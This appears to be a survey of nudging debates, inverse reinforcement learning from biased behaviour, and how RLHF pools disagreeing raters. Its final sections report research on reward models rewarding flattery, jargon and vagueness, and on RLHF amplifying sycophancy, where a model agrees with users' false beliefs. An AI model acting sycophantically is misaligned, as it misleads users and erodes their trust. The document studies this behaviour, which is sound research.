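Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off by their own judgement. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of this phrase. Sometimes they mean a judgement that the person actually makes, as when Thaler's dinner guests thanked him for taking away a bowl of cashew nuts that was spoiling their appetites. At other times they mean a judgement that the person would make if he were free of error. Sugden imagines Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and thinks that he eats sensibly. A designer who nudges Bill towards salad is relying on the opinion of a hypothetical, better-informed Bill.

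If most people saw their unhealthy choices as lapses, the difference would matter less. Sugden doubts that they do. He imagines a questionnaire for Jane, who is overweight and usually chooses cream cake although she knows what dieticians advise. She might admit that she can't resist it. Or she might say that she has no wish to live to a great age, that her friends eat just as much sugar, or that expert advice keeps changing. An observer might find mistakes in all these answers, but Jane herself admits a mistake only in the first. Sugden guesses that few people would give that answer, though he has no data.

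Sunstein replies by distinguishing three kinds of cases. In the first, people know what they want and need help to get it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but sometimes forgets, so he is glad to get text reminders from his doctor. In the second, people know they have a self-control problem, such as a smoker who wishes he could quit. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did.

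Mary's choice of health plan is the remaining kind of case, in which people will be content with either outcome. So is Thomas's decision about an operation. He is unsure about it, and he has it if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, but refuses if the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein concedes that people's own judgements can't settle such cases, although they still rule out any plan that Mary would dislike. To choose between Bronze and Gold, he would look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

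In his rejoinder, Sugden points out that Thomas may not stay content. Just before the operation, he might read a medical website that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. His judgement after the nudge depends on context as much as his judgement before it did, so Thaler and Sunstein can't use it to determine the context in which he should choose. Sugden argues that they need a preference that doesn't vary with context, which means they are again assuming the agent in the shell.

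Sugden also criticises the survey because it counted any self-control issue, however small, and because respondents were first told that many others believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He would rather see how many people restrict themselves when they can. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a "panic button", which gamblers used to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week.

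The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues is a better test, and its results support Sunstein's view, because most participants who could limit their own app use did so. Sugden has since called his own scepticism about self-control problems perhaps too casual. But this evidence doesn't help with the cases of Mary and Thomas, who are not struggling with temptation.

### Defending nudges without the inner agent

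Hausman now agrees with Infante and colleagues about the inner agent, but he still thinks some nudges are justified. In his main example, a friend who is close to diabetic eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. She may feel that her true self would have refused. Hausman points out that she could be wrong, and may really be an epicure still influenced by a strict upbringing. A policy maker has no way to find out whether she is.

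He proposes judging the choice by general rules of prudence instead. Fruit is healthier than mousse, better health is good for people, and mousse has no important advantage in other respects. That is enough to justify putting the fruit at the front of a cafeteria, because anyone who wants mousse can still take it. Such rules would be a poor basis for a ban, because two helpings of mousse are not bad for everyone.

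Hausman acknowledges that this gives up the idea that people are the final judges of their own welfare. It also assumes that the designer has the authority to promote benefits that almost nobody disputes. I think this fairly describes what many designers already do. But it works best where the rules are uncontroversial, and Mary's employer has no rule of prudence for deciding whether a cheaper plan or fuller cover is better for her.

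Bernheim replies that his method doesn't need an inner agent, because it corrects only misunderstandings of fact. In an experiment he ran with two colleagues, people valued the same investment under two descriptions, such as $100 that grows at 7% a year for ten years and $100 that becomes $197 in ten years. If someone who doesn't understand compound interest values the two differently, Bernheim treats the value she gave when the payout was stated as the correct one.

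In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden objects that a rate of return and a final payout are like two languages for describing the same investment, and neither is more correct. A saver with no financial training probably doesn't work out a payout and then decide how much she minds waiting for it. If she doesn't work one out, she has no belief about the payout for an economist to correct.

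Bernheim suggests checking whether people would pay for the information they lack. A saver who sees only the interest rate might pay to learn the final payout, while one who sees the payout might pay nothing to learn the rate. I think that result would answer much of Sugden's objection, because the savers themselves would show which description they need.

### Preferences that people build as they choose

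Critics and defenders of purification mostly agree that people often work out their preferences as they choose. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) argues that this can be reasonable, because the way a choice is presented often contains information.

People rate a medical treatment more highly if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. The two statements are logically equivalent, but speakers are more likely to mention survival when a treatment does better than the usual one, so a listener who knows little about the alternatives has some reason to be encouraged. Defaults can convey information in the same way. When McKenzie and colleagues asked people to imagine setting the default for organ donation, those who were willing to donate were much more likely to make everyone a donor by default. Other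 participants took the default as a sign of what the policy makers recommended.

Their most detailed example concerns two applicants for a programming job. One has a 3.8 grade average and has written 10 programs in an unfamiliar computer language, while the other has a 3.1 average and has written 70. Among participants who saw only one applicant, those who saw the one with better grades offered a higher salary. Participants who saw both offered more to the one with more experience. Someone who sees a single applicant can't tell whether 10 programs is a lot, so the apparent reversal of preference may reflect a difference in information.

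To test this explanation, Sher and McKenzie asked participants to estimate the low, average and high levels of experience among applicants for the job. They then gave these estimates to new participants, who each evaluated only one applicant. Their evaluations showed the same reversal, depending on whether the estimates came from someone who had seen one applicant or both. So the original participants seem to have changed their beliefs about the applicants, not what they valued in a programmer.

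This weakens the case against true preferences, since a designer who models what people infer from a frame may find stable preferences underneath. But such inferences can't explain every reversal. Infante and colleagues describe a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. Inference can't explain this difference because the time of day gave them no information about the following week's snacks.

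For choices that do depend on information, McKenzie and colleagues recommend stating it openly. A patient who knows that 85% of people survive with the standard treatment will be less affected by whether her doctor gives the new treatment's survival rate or its death rate.

### What to aim for instead

Sugden would judge policies by the opportunities they give people. Suppose you are 30 and choosing a pension. You don't know whether at 75 you will want to go on a world cruise, hire a carer or leave a large legacy to charity, but you still know that a larger pension is better than a smaller one, other things being equal. In the same way, one set of options offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other and more. We can make this comparison without knowing what anyone prefers, or whether their preferences are consistent.

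Sugden addresses his advice to citizens, not to a planner who acts for them. Citizens might want a regulator to correct their errors, but only errors that they recognise. Most people would admit that they don't read all the small print in an insurance contract, so they could accept a rule that makes insurers display the important clauses. Sunstein supports fuel economy standards for cars, arguing that buyers neglect running costs. Sugden replies that this argument won't persuade citizens unless the buyers themselves believe that they neglect these costs.

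The opportunity criterion gives Mary's employer little help in choosing a default, because Mary has the same opportunity to choose Bronze or Gold under either one. People can also dislike having more options, as do the students who would pay for everyone on campus to leave TikTok. Sugden concedes that he wrote relatively little in his book about people who want to restrict themselves, and that he did not consider whether giving one person more options might directly reduce another's sense of control.

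Another option is to measure well-being directly. The employer could assign the two plans at random and compare how satisfied people are a year later. But these measures have some of the same problems as choices. People asked about their lives as a whole give more weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about, so their reports of happiness also depend on context. They may also have adapted to hardship, as the widows in Singur perhaps had. And someone who takes a stressful job because it matters to her may report less happiness without having made a mistake. Bernheim thinks that attempts to measure well-being directly face serious conceptual difficulties.

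In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, instead of taking preferences as its main target. These would be norms that the people it affects could negotiate and agree on. A tutoring system, for example, might follow norms that students, parents and teachers all accept, and so refuse to write a student's essay even when the student wants it to. Human professions already work a bit like this, since a good doctor has duties to her patients that don't depend on knowing how they rank every option.

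I think this is promising for the same reason Hausman's rules of prudence are. People can often agree on what a tutor should do without agreeing on what makes a life go well. But the designer still has to find out what the affected people would accept, and their answers could also depend on the framing of the question.

### Which methods survive the critique

If the critics are right, the most defensible methods are those that don't need a complete hidden ranking. Sugden accepts that P* involves no inner agent as long as the designer doesn't discard any choices, but under that condition P* often leaves too many options unranked to be useful. Correcting a plain error of fact, as in Gertrude's case, is also defensible. Limits that people choose for themselves are defensible too, because the people who use them have recognised the problem.

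Goldin and Reck's estimate for the consistent choosers still stands, but their estimates for the default followers assume that the followers have a preference apart from the default. If many of them don't, no amount of data could make those estimates correct, and the employer would need another reason for its choice of default. Naik and Reck's planner has a similar problem, because it makes no sense to ask how likely a frame is to reveal the true preference if there isn't one. The planner could still use the same weights to compromise between a person's conflicting judgements.

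Methods that work backwards from a model of mistakes can still be defended if their designers make weaker claims about them. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about medical risks, but her answers don't fit expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Bleichrodt and colleagues estimate how far she departs from the theory, for instance by giving too much weight to small probabilities. They then correct her answers for these departures and use the corrected answers to choose the treatment.

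Infante and colleagues deny that this reveals what the patient really wanted. If the survey told the patient that a risk was 1%, she presumably believed it, so the doctor had no false belief to correct. But they would accept the same calculation as "regularisation", which means simplifying untidy data to fit a model, as when an economist studying where unemployed people live assigns a single home to someone with two addresses. The doctor has to choose a treatment, and the adjusted answers may be the best guide available, provided the doctor remembers that the model made them consistent, not the patient.

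## Learning a reward function from biased human behaviour

The doctor who adjusts an unconscious patient's survey answers assumes something about how the patient chose them. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of assumption on a larger scale. Behaviour alone fits any reward function, so the learner has to assume a decision procedure before it can infer anything, and a wrong assumption can make everything it infers wrong.

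### Propose, predict, update

Suppose a learner has watched a woman go out for lunch three times. She went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. The learner first proposes some reward functions, say one that makes doughnuts better by 1 and one that makes the café better by 1, and treats them as equally likely. It then predicts what she would do under each. With the logit choice rule and σ = 1, she would choose doughnuts 73% of the time under the first and 27% under the second. Finally, it compares these predictions with what she did. The probability of her three choices is

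0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.144 if she prefers doughnuts

0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.053 if she prefers the café

so the learner now gives doughnuts a probability of 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.053), or 73%.

This is the Bayesian version of the method, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. Most real problems have too many possible reward functions to list, so researchers often describe each option by a few features, such as a route's length and number of turns, and let the learner search for the weight that people put on each feature. In Brian Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method, the learner starts with some weights, works out how a person with those weights would behave, and compares the average of each feature in the simulated and real behaviour. If real drivers spend 20 minutes of a typical trip on main roads and the simulated ones spend 15, the learner raises the weight on main roads.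 The search ends when the averages match for every feature. Rawat and Rust explain that these are also the weights that make the observed choices most probable under the logit rule. Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had kept back for testing.

Predicting behaviour is the expensive step, because the value of an action depends on everything that may follow it:

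Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δE[V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward for action a in state s, δ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. The person chooses by the logit rule, with Q in place of utility. The learner has to solve this equation for all the states together, and again for each new reward function it tries.

### The same method in economics

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models carry out the same two nested calculations, an outer search over reward functions and an inner prediction of behaviour. Rust's original method solves the inner problem again for every candidate reward function. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided this by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and using them to calculate the value of the future. If the reward function is a weighted sum of known features, economists need to do this calculation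 only once. Where there are too many states to list, researchers in both fields now use neural networks to approximate the values.

Economists mostly use the reward function to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. Denmark, for instance, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past data contain little evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

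Economists and computer scientists usually assume that people know the true odds of each action's possible outcomes. If people don't, their false beliefs will distort the inferred rewards. For example, a driver who avoids a road because she wrongly thinks it is always jammed will appear to dislike the road itself. When the reward is clear, an economist can infer the beliefs instead. Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and used the direction of their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little work in either field on people who can't work out the best action.

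### What a rational person leaves open

Some ambiguity would remain even if the woman had no biases and the learner knew it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that we can replace any reward function r by

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + δE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where h is any function of the state, without changing what the person would do. The new reward function adds a bonus for arriving somewhere and takes it back when she leaves. Over a whole journey the bonuses cancel, except for the one at her starting point, which she can't change.

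One member of this family is the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities. With σ = 1, a driver who takes the motorway 90% of the time and the side road 10% gets a reward of −0.1 for the motorway and −2.3 for the side road. These rewards reproduce her behaviour exactly. But she takes the motorway because it is usually fast, and the rewards don't depend on speed. If roadworks slowed the motorway down, she would switch to the side road, but a machine that maximised these rewards would still take the motorway.

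Justin Fu and colleagues demonstrated this problem by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A robot that had learned by imitation then failed completely. Another, whose reward function the researchers had tried to separate from the way its body moved, developed a new crawling gait.

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward for one action in every state. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. If readers regret giving up, the other rewards will also be wrong, but the model will fit the observed choices just as well. Another way is to observe the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved that this can determine the rewards up to a constant.

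A designer may not need to know the rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the logarithm of the choice probabilities gives the right difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. This works because the bonuses again cancel, so each policy's total changes by the same amount. A designer could therefore calculate how much more a reader would gain from one reading plan than from another without knowing what any chapter is worth to her.

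Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, keeps the whole set of utility functions that fit the observed choices. The method is based on Afriat's theorem, which tests whether someone's purchases at different prices could all maximise one utility function. A single estimate would mean little here, because any increasing transformation of it would fit equally well.

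### A doughnut on the way to the café

The assumed decision procedure can matter even more than these ambiguities. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a hypothetical Alice, who sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the same chain was closer to where she started. She should have gone to that branch if she wanted a doughnut, or kept walking if she wanted the café.

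Temptation can explain both parts of Alice's walk. Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of something d steps away by 1 + kd and produces reversals much like those of the quasi-hyperbolic model. Suppose k = 1 and Alice gets a utility of 10 from a doughnut and 18 from a meal at the café. The closer doughnut shop is 3 steps from her starting point, the one on her route is 4 steps away, and the café is 6 steps away.

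| Where Alice is | Closer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the route | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 = 2.5 | 10/5 = 2.0 | 18/7 = 2.6 |
| At the door of the shop on the route | (behind her) | 10 | 18/3 = 6.0 |

At the start of the walk, the café looks best to Alice, but at the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut does. She would take the same walk if the café had any value between 17.5 and 30, so a learner who knew about her discounting would conclude that she prefers the café, even though she ate a doughnut. Alice is naive about her own future choices. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop.

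The learner isn't told whether the person it observes is like Alice, like Beth or never tempted. Each possible explanation of the person's choices therefore combines a set of utilities with a type of person, a strength of discounting, an amount of noise and a set of beliefs, and the learner updates the probabilities of all these combinations together.

Evans and colleagues gave their model three lunch choices by one person, who went to the doughnut chain twice and once took Beth's long route to the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the long walk as noise. Their model, which allows for time inconsistency, infers a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because the long walk makes sense only if she was avoiding temptation.

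A probability of 59% is only a little above even, and it depends on the learner's prior assumptions. It would be higher if the learner had initially considered very noisy behaviour less likely. False beliefs can also look like self-control. If a noodle shop in the same direction as the long route is closed, the walker may have gone that way thinking it was open, then settled for the café.

Evans and colleagues checked whether such inferences are sensible by asking people to make them. When 120 participants knew that the walker liked the café and had accurate beliefs, they gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Participants without this background more often mentioned false beliefs or a liking for one particular doughnut shop, which the model also inferred. For the three lunches, 54% of 50 participants thought the person preferred the café, but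 the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. Comparing the model with human judges also cannot reveal mistakes they share, and Evans and colleagues made finding a better standard a priority.

### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to decide beforehand which biases the person might have. If the person's actual bias isn't among them, the learner may wrongly infer a preference from it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that modelled only temptation might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

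Shah and colleagues tried to learn the decision procedure itself. They trained a neural network to take a map and a reward function and predict the route a person would take. The people were simulated, and some were overconfident, short-sighted or open to temptation. Because of the impossibility theorem, the researchers still needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the person's reward function for some tasks, so it could learn the procedure from those and use it to infer rewards in the rest. In the second, the researchers assumed that the person was close to optimal, which rules out someone who always takes the worst action.

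Learning the procedure could give better results than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned much less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss was far larger than the gain. This finding partly reflects the limits of networks in 2019, and better ones might reverse it. The method would still need its assumptions, though, and the first is already a strong one because people may well have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

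### How a bias can help

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biases can make a person easier to understand, provided that the learner models those biases correctly. The study used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check what a learner infers.

Noise is the simplest case, because under the logit rule a person's mistakes reveal how much better one option is than another.

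Short-sighted behaviour can also reveal more about a person's reward function than far-sighted behaviour does. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who had to merge into traffic and had one of four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so a learner gained almost no information by watching her. A driver who planned three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Watching her gave the learner about half the information it needed to tell the four reward functions apart.

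Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of bias in randomly generated decision problems. With enough data, seven of them, at some strength, made the person's reward function easier to infer than a rational person's. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. At other strengths, particularly extreme ones, the biases often made the reward function harder to infer.

Uncertainty about the facts can help in a similar way. A doctor who treats the plainly ill and sends home the plainly healthy reveals nothing about how she weighs a missed illness against an unnecessary treatment. If she starts to treat people once their chance of being ill reaches 20%, she must think a missed illness is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that such trade-offs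 are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that they can be identified even when people don't decide optimally.

### How wrong the model can be

Chan and colleagues' encouraging result requires a precise model of the bias. When they gave the learner the logit rule instead, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guesses. For example, a walker who looks only a few steps ahead may go to a small reward nearby without noticing a much larger one farther away. A learner built to assume she saw both will infer that the nearby reward is almost as good.

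A learner with a roughly correct model of the person's bias often inferred much more about the reward than one that used the logit rule. This was true of learners that knew the type of bias but not its strength, and of learners that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount rate.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate also study the effects of a wrong model in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove one pessimistic and one optimistic theorem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from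 the right ones. They describe a reward function by a list of parameters θ, such as the weights on different features.

The pessimistic theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as we like, but for whom the inferred parameters θ̃ are far from the true ones θ*:

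‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × the largest squared distance between any two reward functions

The proof constructs a hypothetical person who is especially likely to take the exact actions in the learner's data. For example, if the learner saw a driver turn the wheel by 12.3 degrees, this person is especially likely to turn it by 12.3 degrees, but not by 12.2 or 12.4. These spikes in probability are too narrow to affect the overall divergence much, but they fall on the only points the learner has observed. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave like this.

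The optimistic theorem excludes such people by requiring the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The theorem then says that

expected value of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × the model's average error

where c measures how strong the concavity is. Halving the model's error halves this limit on the squared error in the reward function. The condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem, but many natural biases seem to satisfy it. Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases in grid navigation and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and also used demonstrations by real people. Small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward function.

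This is consistent with the poor results Chan and colleagues got with the logit rule, because treating a short-sighted person as far-sighted can be a large error. But a designer can't tell how large the error is from how well the model fits. The theorem compares the person's behaviour with what the model predicts *given her true reward function*, which the designer doesn't know. A model that assumes the cake hater does what she likes best fits perfectly once the learner has inferred that she loves cake, even though the same model would predict that she never eats it if given her true reward function.

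The theorem also limits only the error in the parameters, not the harm from acting on them. Hong and colleagues point out that a new environment can magnify a small difference between the inferred reward function and the true one.

### People who are still learning

The methods so far assume that a person's decision procedure stays the same, but people who are new to something get better at it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a film service whose customer is still finding out what she likes. She learns how much she enjoys each film, while the service sees only which ones she picks.

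Their first approach assumes only that she learns well enough for her regret to grow more slowly than the number of films she watches. Her regret is the enjoyment she would have had from always choosing her favourite genre, minus the enjoyment she actually had. If her regret is at most the square root of the number of films, for instance, she loses at most 10 films' worth of enjoyment over her first 100 films, and at most 100 films' worth over her first 10,000.

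The service can then do nearly as well as she does by guessing that her favourite genre is whatever she chose last time. If her enjoyment of each film is between 0 and 1, the service's total regret is at most hers plus 1, because its guesses are her choices one film later. A similar guarantee holds when her choices affect which situation she faces next, but the service's total regret is then at most hers plus the number of possible situations.

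The service can't be sure of learning anything beyond her favourite. Suppose she picks a thriller every time. She may enjoy only thrillers, or she may enjoy every genre equally. She has no regret in either case, so her choices fit both, and no method can infer the right reward function in both. In the worst case, the total error in the inferred reward function grows in proportion to the number of films.

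Their second approach assumes that she follows the logit rule, using her current estimate of how much she likes each genre, and that these estimates approach the truth. The service can then count how often she has chosen each genre and invert the logit formula to infer how much more she likes one than another. Suppose she likes thrillers more than comedies by 1, with σ = 1, but chooses between them at random for the first 20 films. She then knows her own taste and picks thrillers 73% of the time. If her choices match these odds exactly, the service will infer a gap of 0.47 after 40 films, 0.89 after 200 and 0.98 after 1,000, because the random early choices become a smaller share of the record.

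| What the service wants to infer | Customer whose average regret vanishes | Customer who follows the logit rule with improving estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Her favourite option | Possible | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities that fit her true tastes | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Her whole reward function | Impossible | Possible |

An accurate reward function would also reveal an option that is at least close to her favourite, so a guarantee of finding such an option is not entirely conjectural. However, the guarantee for the whole reward function becomes weak when she chooses some genres very rarely, because the service then has little evidence about them. The conjectured guarantees would not weaken in this case.

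The second approach assumes that her estimates of what she enjoys approach the truth, so it can't account for lasting mistakes, such as always overestimating how much she will like a long documentary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that the logit rule is not a realistic account of limited reasoning, since a person who followed it exactly would need to know the value of every option.

If the service has learned only that thrillers are her favourite, it can recommend them until she has seen them all. It then has to predict what she likes second best, and it could have learned this only from the times she chose something else.

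## Learning from the ratings of people who disagree

The film service learns about one customer at a time, but companies that train language models usually pool many people's judgements and fit one reward function to all of them. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Raters first see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The company then fits a reward model, which scores each answer so that differences in score predict the raters' choices by the logit rule. Finally, it trains the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

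### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A, with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B. The other 40% strongly prefer B, with a utility of 10 for B and 0 for A. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward is higher for A by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the average utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B.

More ratings would not help. If B were worth only 1 to the minority, the ratings would be the same, but A would be better on average. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In their example, a company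 trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly improves its advice for most students and badly harms the few who need the money.

Noisy choices can reveal some of the missing information. If every rater in the first example followed the logit rule with σ = 1, the 60% would pick A only 73% of the time, while the 40% would almost always pick B. A would then win only 44% of the comparisons. The fitted reward would be higher for B, but only by 0.25, when the gap in average utility is 3.4. Someone who already picks B nearly every time can't pick it much more often, however strongly she prefers it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that even with noisy choices, the ranking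 by average reward can't be learned without some information about who gave which rating.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show what the reward model learns instead. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by their average share of wins. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

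| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. This order depends on what else the raters compared, since A would have come first if the company had left out C. B does well because everybody ranks it first or second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason some chatbots feel like "the safe average".

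Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the ranking fitted to pooled ratings usually matches the ranking by average utility. Pooling causes problems when people disagree much more about some answers than about others, as they do about the grants.

### Scores with a spread

A company that can't resolve a disagreement may still want to know where it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

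P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that sometimes beats excellent answers and sometimes loses to poor ones gets a large s. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, this spread doesn't vanish with more data, because it represents differences between raters or between their reasons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a set of ratings published by the AI company Anthropic. Half the raters had judged which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful, but the reward models were trained without this information. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range did so only 13% of the time, and was nearly as accurate about helpfulness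 (66% against 68%).

The improvement came from the caution. Ranking answers by the same model's average scores put the harmful one first 32% of the time. Caution makes sense when the worst case is a dangerous answer, but in matters of taste it could favour a dull answer that nobody minds over one that many people would love. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also argues for replacing single scores with distributions, and uses one principle to derive several rules for acting on those distributions.

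### How much users can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much users can lose from pooling. Its measure, called distortion, is a worst-case ratio: the highest average utility that any permitted model could give users, divided by the average utility that the trained model gives them.

They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the logit rule with the same amount of noise. Let λ be 1/σ, so that a higher λ means less noise. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

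(λ/2) × (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

even with unlimited users. This is 1.08 for λ = 1 and about 2.5 for λ = 5.

An example with λ = 5 shows where the loss comes from. Suppose that 20% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 80% get 0.1 from every answer except A, which gives them nothing. When users compare A with another answer, nearly everyone in the first group picks A, and so do 38% of the second group, by mistake. A therefore wins half the time. Every other answer also wins half the time, so the totals don't distinguish A from the rest. But A has an average utility of 0.2, and the others only 0.08. If there are many answers, a company that has to guess will almost certainly miss A. It might find A if each user made several comparisons, because some users would pick A every time.

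Standard RLHF can do worse than this limit. When λ is large, its distortion can be at least twice the limit, even if the company lets the trained model differ from the starting model by any amount. If the trained model has to stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with λ. This can happen when raters mostly compare two answers with a popular third one that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model then learns how each of the two fares against the third, and can rank the two in the wrong order. Those two are the only answers the trained model can realistically choose between.

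A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee in both settings. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. The guarantee is still weak when λ is large. In the first example, where raters made no mistakes, Nash learning would choose A, as ordinary RLHF does. The guarantees cover the worst case, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how much real users lose.

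### Errors that raters share

Raters can also share a bias. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or more conversational answers may win votes even when they are no more informative.

Estimates of how strongly raters prefer longer answers vary. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest preference. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal writing, reports a much larger effect. Raters judged pairs of answers again after the shorter answer had been made the longer one, and about 66% of their above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. But a good legal answer often has to be long to cover unusual cases. As with shoppers who pay more for Bayer aspirin, the choices don't show how much of the preference is a mistake.

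Reward models can exaggerate such tendencies. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. Raters chose an answer laid out as a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer was not, and an answer containing jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The researchers then rewrote answers to add one such feature while changing as little else as possible. Reward models trained on this data disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39% of the rewritten pairs, and on more than half of those that added jargon or vagueness. Further training on examples that penalised the features reduced overall disagreement to 32.5%.

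Training the language model can magnify a bias again. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In an idealised version of the final training step, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

starting probability × e^(t × reward)

where t is how hard the company optimises. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief half the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. The fitted gap is again 0.41, so training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power of t. With t = 5, the model ends up agreeing 88% of the time.

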